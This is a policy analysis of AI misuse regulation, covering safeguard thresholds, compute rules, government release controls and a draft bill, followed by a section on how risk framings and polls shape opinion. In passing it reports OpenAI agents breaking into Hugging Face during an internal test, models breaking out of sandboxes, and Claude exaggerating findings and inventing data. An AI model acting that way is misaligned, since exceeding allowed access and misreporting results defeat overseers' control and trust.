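Safeguards also cost money and annoy honest users. Constantin put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms. If users were asking for much the same things before and after, Anthropic was later willing to answer most of the requests it had been blocking. Three months later, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests of all kinds than the version before it, according to Help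 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

### When rivals don't follow the same rule

A voluntary threshold binds only the company that wrote it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

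The argument against pausing alone is reasonable for one company but bad if everybody adopts it, since no company will pause if each waits for the others. Anthropic has tried to limit the problem by promising to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can show strong safety measures that it can't yet match. But these promises apply only when a model can largely automate AI research, so skill at biology or hacking would not trigger them.

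In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). Under its earlier rule, it would release nothing above "medium risk".

Both companies are relying on marginal risk. The US standards agency, NIST, does the same in its voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which advises developers to choose safeguards in proportion to the risk their model adds. The second version came out in January 2025.

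NIST's comparison helps in deciding whether withholding a model would achieve anything. But if developers use it to justify releasing a model, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and the company must publish how it compared itself with competitors.

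### Computing power as a stand-in

A capability such as "could help a beginner make a weapon" is hard to write into law, because someone has to test for it and companies will dispute the test. The EU's AI Act therefore uses the amount of computing in training, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of chips doing a billion billion calculations a second would need about 116 days to reach that. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

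This rule is attractive because a developer knows how much computing a model will use before training is finished, and the figure is difficult to fake. But computing becomes a worse measure of skill every year. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, an ability that took 10²⁵ calculations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a new model with the same skill would fall well below the threshold. This is the falling cost of catching up that Toner describes. Specialised biology models, like those that helped researchers design new viruses, need far less computing than the largest chatbots, and the rule doesn't cover them because they aren't general-purpose.

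California combined the two approaches. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). The law identifies developers partly by training computation and requires the large ones to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Companies must set and publish thresholds, but they choose where those thresholds lie.

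### Nineteen days in June

The American government stepped in more directly in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, as Axios reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the law and national security website Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls three days after the release to force Anthropic to withdraw both models, which did not return until 1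 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's analysis treats the result as licensing in practice. That is more convincing than the reply the government could make, that the order is voluntary and that it has intervened only a few times. After seeing a competitor lose its two best products for nineteen days, a developer planning a launch would be reckless to refuse a government request.

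The country's current arrangement is also worse than an ordinary licence in that developers don't know which abilities would lead to an order. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. A restaurant applying to sell alcohol, by contrast, can look up the conditions and appeal if the council refuses.

The withdrawal also covered Fable 5, which passed riskier questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A rule based on what ordinary customers could get from the two products might not have covered Fable. When Fable came back, Anthropic published more detail about how it sorts hacking requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

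Controls on release also do not cover what happens before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and holding back a product would not have stopped them. To try to close this gap, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

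On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

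The critics had a good case that Anthropic was being inconsistent. In earlier policy proposals, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in those proposals, and had listed licensing evaluators as something Congress might do.

The demand for "imminent" danger is the more serious weakness. A model that can help with a weapon may be on sale for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and a judge may not accept that the harm is imminent until it is too late to prevent. OpenAI restricted Astra, and Anthropic restricted Opus 4, because they couldn't rule out a risk. A government with the same evidence would probably lose in court under this bill. Still, the June orders show why a developer would want a judge involved, and a lower standard of proof would keep that protection without making the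 government's power useless.

### Rules about what people do

Rules on use avoid most of these measurement problems. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated sexual images of children under an amendment to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Commission and *The National Law Review*. The ban applies to apps built on old and new image models alike, and regulators can enforce it without testing a model's hacking ability or counting the calculations used to train it.

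In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The main advantage of a use rule like this is that it punishes the person who did the harm without restricting people who use the same software for holiday photographs. Safeguards triggered by capability affect every customer, including the biologists whose requests Fable 5 refused.

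One disadvantage of rules on use is that offenders can be hard to catch. Suppose a fraudster makes $20,000 from a scheme and faces a $500,000 fine. If the police catch one offender in a hundred, the expected fine is $5,000 and the scheme still makes money. They would have to catch more than one in 25 to make it unprofitable. AI may make offenders harder to catch, because one person can now run a larger scheme from another country.

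Damages also deter only up to a point, because hardly any individual could repay the cost of a worm like NotPetya. Being sued for billions of dollars is no more of a threat to an offender than being sued for everything they own. If developers shared the liability, someone able to pay would also be liable, but courts would then have to decide how much the model contributed, which is again a question about capability.

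Rules on use can also take effect late. The same amendment that created the app ban postponed the EU's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These duties are meant to prevent the kind of careless use that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams.

### Cases that each kind of rule misses

Capability thresholds do very little about the misuse of weak models. Suppose a thousand gangs each use a cheap chatbot to steal $1 million a year. Together they take $1 billion a year, yet no model involved comes near any company's threshold. SB 53 would not count this as catastrophic either, because its definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. OpenAI deliberately leaves out such harm. As it explained in *Updating our Preparedness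 Framework*, it tracks only dangers that are, among other things, new and either instantaneous or irreversible. Thresholds would have missed Boko Haram's use of 2023 chatbots for the same reason.

Lowering the thresholds would not help much. They would have to cover models that people have already downloaded and that can help with a fraudulent letter as easily as with a spelling mistake. Fraud laws, payment checks and the other measures in the case for resilience suit this kind of harm better, because it happens often enough for banks and police to learn from it.

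The case for rules based on capability is stronger when the harm is rare and catastrophic, because punishing misuse comes too late for the victims. Japan executed the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo in 2018, more than twenty years after the attack on the Tokyo subway. Attackers who expect to die also have less reason to fear a court. The critical post about OpenAI's framework has the best reply. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse, so a company can withdraw the model in time.

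Basing precautions on observed misuse works for a model on the developer's own servers, provided its monitoring is good. It doesn't work if the harm jumps once a model removes a bottleneck, because there may be no small cases to notice first. It also doesn't work for open-weight models, because any precaution that depends on the developer has to come before release, when the only evidence is about capability.

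Some rules now combine the two approaches. Anthropic tests a model's capability to decide whether it needs strong safeguards, then applies rules about use to decide which requests those safeguards block. Fable 5.1, for example, will look for flaws in a program's source code, which the program's owner normally has, but not in the compiled version, which is often all that an attacker has. The line is imperfect, because some attackers have the source code, particularly for open-source software, and some honest researchers have only the compiled program. But it lets Anthropic help most defenders with a model that it would otherwise have to withhold from them.

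Nobody can enforce such a line for open-weight models, so a government can either restrict their release based on tests that may be wrong, or allow it and rely on the police to deal with misuse.

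## How do descriptions of AI risk affect opinion and policy?

A government's choice between restricting open-weight models and leaving misuse to the police depends partly on which danger its ministers have in mind. Every description of a danger stresses some features and leaves out others, and researchers call the result a framing. For example, a newspaper could describe this year's 100,000 recorded software flaws as an arms race, which makes readers think of the military, or as a backlog of repairs, which makes them think of maintenance budgets.

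### Four framings

Most public argument about AI risk uses one of the framings in this table.

| Framing | Who uses it | What they assume about capability | What they usually want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Some AI scientists, company heads and campaigners | Future systems will far surpass people | A pause, or limits on the most capable models |
| Present harms | Bender, Hanna and other critics of the industry | Today's systems already do serious damage, and often work worse than advertised | Rules for the employers, police forces and companies that use AI now |
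| National security | Governments and AI companies | The country with the best models gains power over others | Export controls and government tests, or fewer rules at home |
| Hype | Bender and Hanna, LeCun, President Trump | Companies exaggerate what their models can do | Less weight for company warnings, though they agree on little else |

The extinction framing became prominent in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both from 2025, went further and treated disaster as close to certain. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical review, traces both to the same argument, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, become far more intelligent than people and pursue aims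 that kill them, even if no person intends harm.

Sociologist Alex Hanna and Emily Bender describe AI risk in terms of present harms in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, is more concerned with the power that companies gain by putting AI everywhere. The institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* describes an effort to present AI as something that affects people's material lives.

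People cite national security to argue for opposite policies. In June 2026, American officials used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Yet President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Its evidence includes companies' advice to the US government on its AI Action Plan, such as Amazon's claim that open markets and technological dynamism would best serve the country's security.

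Those who see hype also disagree about policy. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise are "two sides of the same coin", because both say that AI is imminent and inevitable and differ only about the outcome. Speaking about jobs in May 2026, LeCun said that company heads "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo (2026), *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). But Bender and Hanna want stricter rules for existing systems, while LeCun mainly wants regulators to leave open models alone. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

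Misuse fits several of these framings. A fake nude picture of a classmate is a present harm, a foreign state's hacking campaign is a security matter, and a deliberately released pathogen could be a threat to humanity. Experts disagree on how to rank AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked their three main worries for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, which is only about twice the 12.5% each risk would have received if everyone had chosen at random. Concentration of power came next, at 23.5%.

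### One report, three readings

The same evidence can support several framings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, took the report as a warning and called for urgent regulation. LeCun complained that Anthropic wanted rules against its open competitors, a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage.

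Bender's argument suggests that the report was also a sales pitch, since saying that a system can do the work of a team of spies advertises its power, just as saying that it could kill everyone does. Anthropic supported this reading by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, which it sells. But it also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to include.

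These readings are compatible, but a motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's model is dangerous. If the company would announce a danger 80% of the time when it was real and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise her estimate to 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2). If the company would announce it 80% of the time either way, her estimate should stay at 50%, and she should look for other evidence.

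AISI's simulated attacks and the automated system that Google found don't confirm how much of the work Claude did, but they make the general warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

What companies propose to governments is the best test of whether they are seeking regulatory capture. If LeCun's accusation were right, Anthropic would push for strict rules that small and open developers couldn't meet. Critics instead complained that Anthropic's 2026 draft bill was too weak. A weak bill could also be a form of capture, since a company may want mild rules to prevent strict ones, but it isn't the kind LeCun described.

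AI companies are also funding opposing political groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay by a technology founder, reports that a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million, and that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes it. The companies would be unlikely to spend so much against one another if they shared a scheme to sell AI by frightening people.

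### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hanna and Bender say that company research about extinction serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They describe the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as toothless and aimed at theoretical threats. The journal *Nature* took a similar position that year in an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

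*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs this kind of argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment and greater prominence for technology executives.
2. Those effects draw attention away from the harm that AI does today.
3. So talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

The paper questions whether fear of AI attracted investment and whether that investment distracts from current harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and may have caused the fear as well. Investment also need not draw attention away from problems such as biased software. The paper does accept that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves.

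*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) is the best experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines with opening lines about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

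Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
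| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. Its statistical significance was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't recur in June, when they had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. People rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and present harms as more likely, whatever headlines they had read.

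Reading five headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or job losses, at least in the few minutes afterward. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants also didn't have to choose between harms, since they could rate every one nine out of ten. A legislative committee with 20 days for hearings does have to choose, because spending five days on extinction leaves only 15 for everything else.

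The experiments don't refute Hanna and Bender's claim, because it was about regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

However, attention to one danger can also increase attention to others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is what normally happens, and the record of Congress gives this some support. Hanna and Bender criticise Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, for asking experts in late 2023 to estimate the probability of doom. He asked at the eighth of nine forums, and others in the series covered work, elections and privacy. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act against fake intimate pictures, but no law on extinction risk. In Europe,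 lawmakers did postpone the AI Act's duties for systems used in hiring and policing. The reasons they gave were late technical standards and the burden on business, so talk of extinction is not the obvious cause.

### From safety to security in Britain

The British government gives a clearer example of one framing replacing another. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park where loss of control was a main topic. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

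The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team at the institute to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

The institute continued much of its other work after the name change, including testing models' knowledge of biology and hacking. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on preventing misalignment. Its trends report that December still had chapters on loss of control and on AI's effects on society, including people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

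The change reduced the institute's attention to bias more than to any other risk. Its new priorities clearly cover a blackmailer who uses AI to make a fake nude picture. They probably don't cover a mistaken arrest like Robert Williams's, which also involved existing AI but not a criminal using it.

This is the displacement that Hanna and Bender feared, since the institute stopped concentrating on bias, one of the present harms they care about most. But ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security, not extinction. The institute might have done little about bias under its old name too, because other British regulators already handle discrimination.

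### What moves people to act

Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction have begun to doubt that they should talk about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Overall, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people.

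Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to an event unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't compare them. The test also measured only relative appeal, so a message could come last and still persuade many people.

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab ran a British trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. It then measured how willing they were to act. On this index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Job losses led the American test but not the British one, which could be due to the country, the method or the five months of news between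 the tests.

Messages about AI can reduce support for regulation as well as increase it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people less willing to regulate AI and more supportive of subsidies for it, while the negative account raised support for regulation. Companies that advertise AI as a way to save energy may therefore reduce support for regulating it, even if they don't mention regulation.

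The extinction framing is more persuasive to people who spend more time considering it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. An audience with a median estimate of 50% before the event is not typical, and some people may have wanted to agree with the speaker they had just heard.

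Campaigners can explain an argument to legislators at length because there are few of them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI, a British campaign group, used the extinction argument to win public backing for AI safety measures from more than 100 members of Parliament, with a team of three. The biggest protest that the campaign group PauseAI had held drew about 300 people in London. An argument that draws few people to a protest may still persuade legislators, so a message test on the general public is a poor guide to what will influence a law.

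Some campaigners combine the framings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a messaging firm held in July and August. The story that appealed to both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future dangers, including catastrophes that people might cause. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that voters for the Greens and for Reform UK, parties that agree on little, both responded to the idea of regulation as a check on billionaires' power.

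### What opinion polls can show

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar 63% in February. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while only 19% said the pace was about right. Because the polls offered different answers, we can't tell from them whether worry rose during the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

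Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that more people were negative than positive about AI in all of them, though the wording changed the size of the majority. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

Poll results on extinction are much less consistent. The table compares Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, and YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

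| Poll | What people told the pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
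| Politico, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

The same person could be counted in both the 73% and the 33%. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction may well be "somewhat concerned", as they would be about a 2% chance that a plane will crash, without calling the risk high. YouGov's question is broader in one way, because it covers every technology, and stricter in another, because it uses "will" instead of "could". The figures show how many people would take the subject seriously if a politician raised it. They are not evidence of how likely extinction is, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it.

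Misuse worries people more than AI acting by itself. Quinnipiac's commentary says Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same ranking in a survey of 2,051 adults. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. That matches the evidence on misuse fairly well, since hacking is where better models have made the clearest difference.

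Polls are weaker evidence about policy, because the answers depend on which alternatives the question offers. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But most people in the CBS survey said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans apparently want both caution and a lead over China, and only the Fox question required them to choose.

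Support for AI restrictions and oversight varied with the wording of the question in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to ban it, compared with 38% when the data centre would have safeguards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Readers may distrust the group's choice of questions, but *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, also found that people preferred safety to innovation and government control to private control.

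A large majority can also have little influence if its members care more about other issues. In a five-country survey in June 2025, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Politicians have little reason to fear losing the votes of people who want an AI law but choose candidates based on other issues, such as food prices.

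### The November 2026 elections

AI was a more prominent issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, though candidates seldom framed it as a danger to humanity. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These are close to the themes that did best in the message tests. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were already organised against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

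Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring stricter safety rules did well. That is only modest evidence that voters rewarded candidates for their views on AI, because when one party does so well, a group's record depends heavily on which candidates it backed.

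The result may affect Congress's attention more than public opinion, which already favored regulation. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda from January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature or, without it, a two-thirds majority in both houses.
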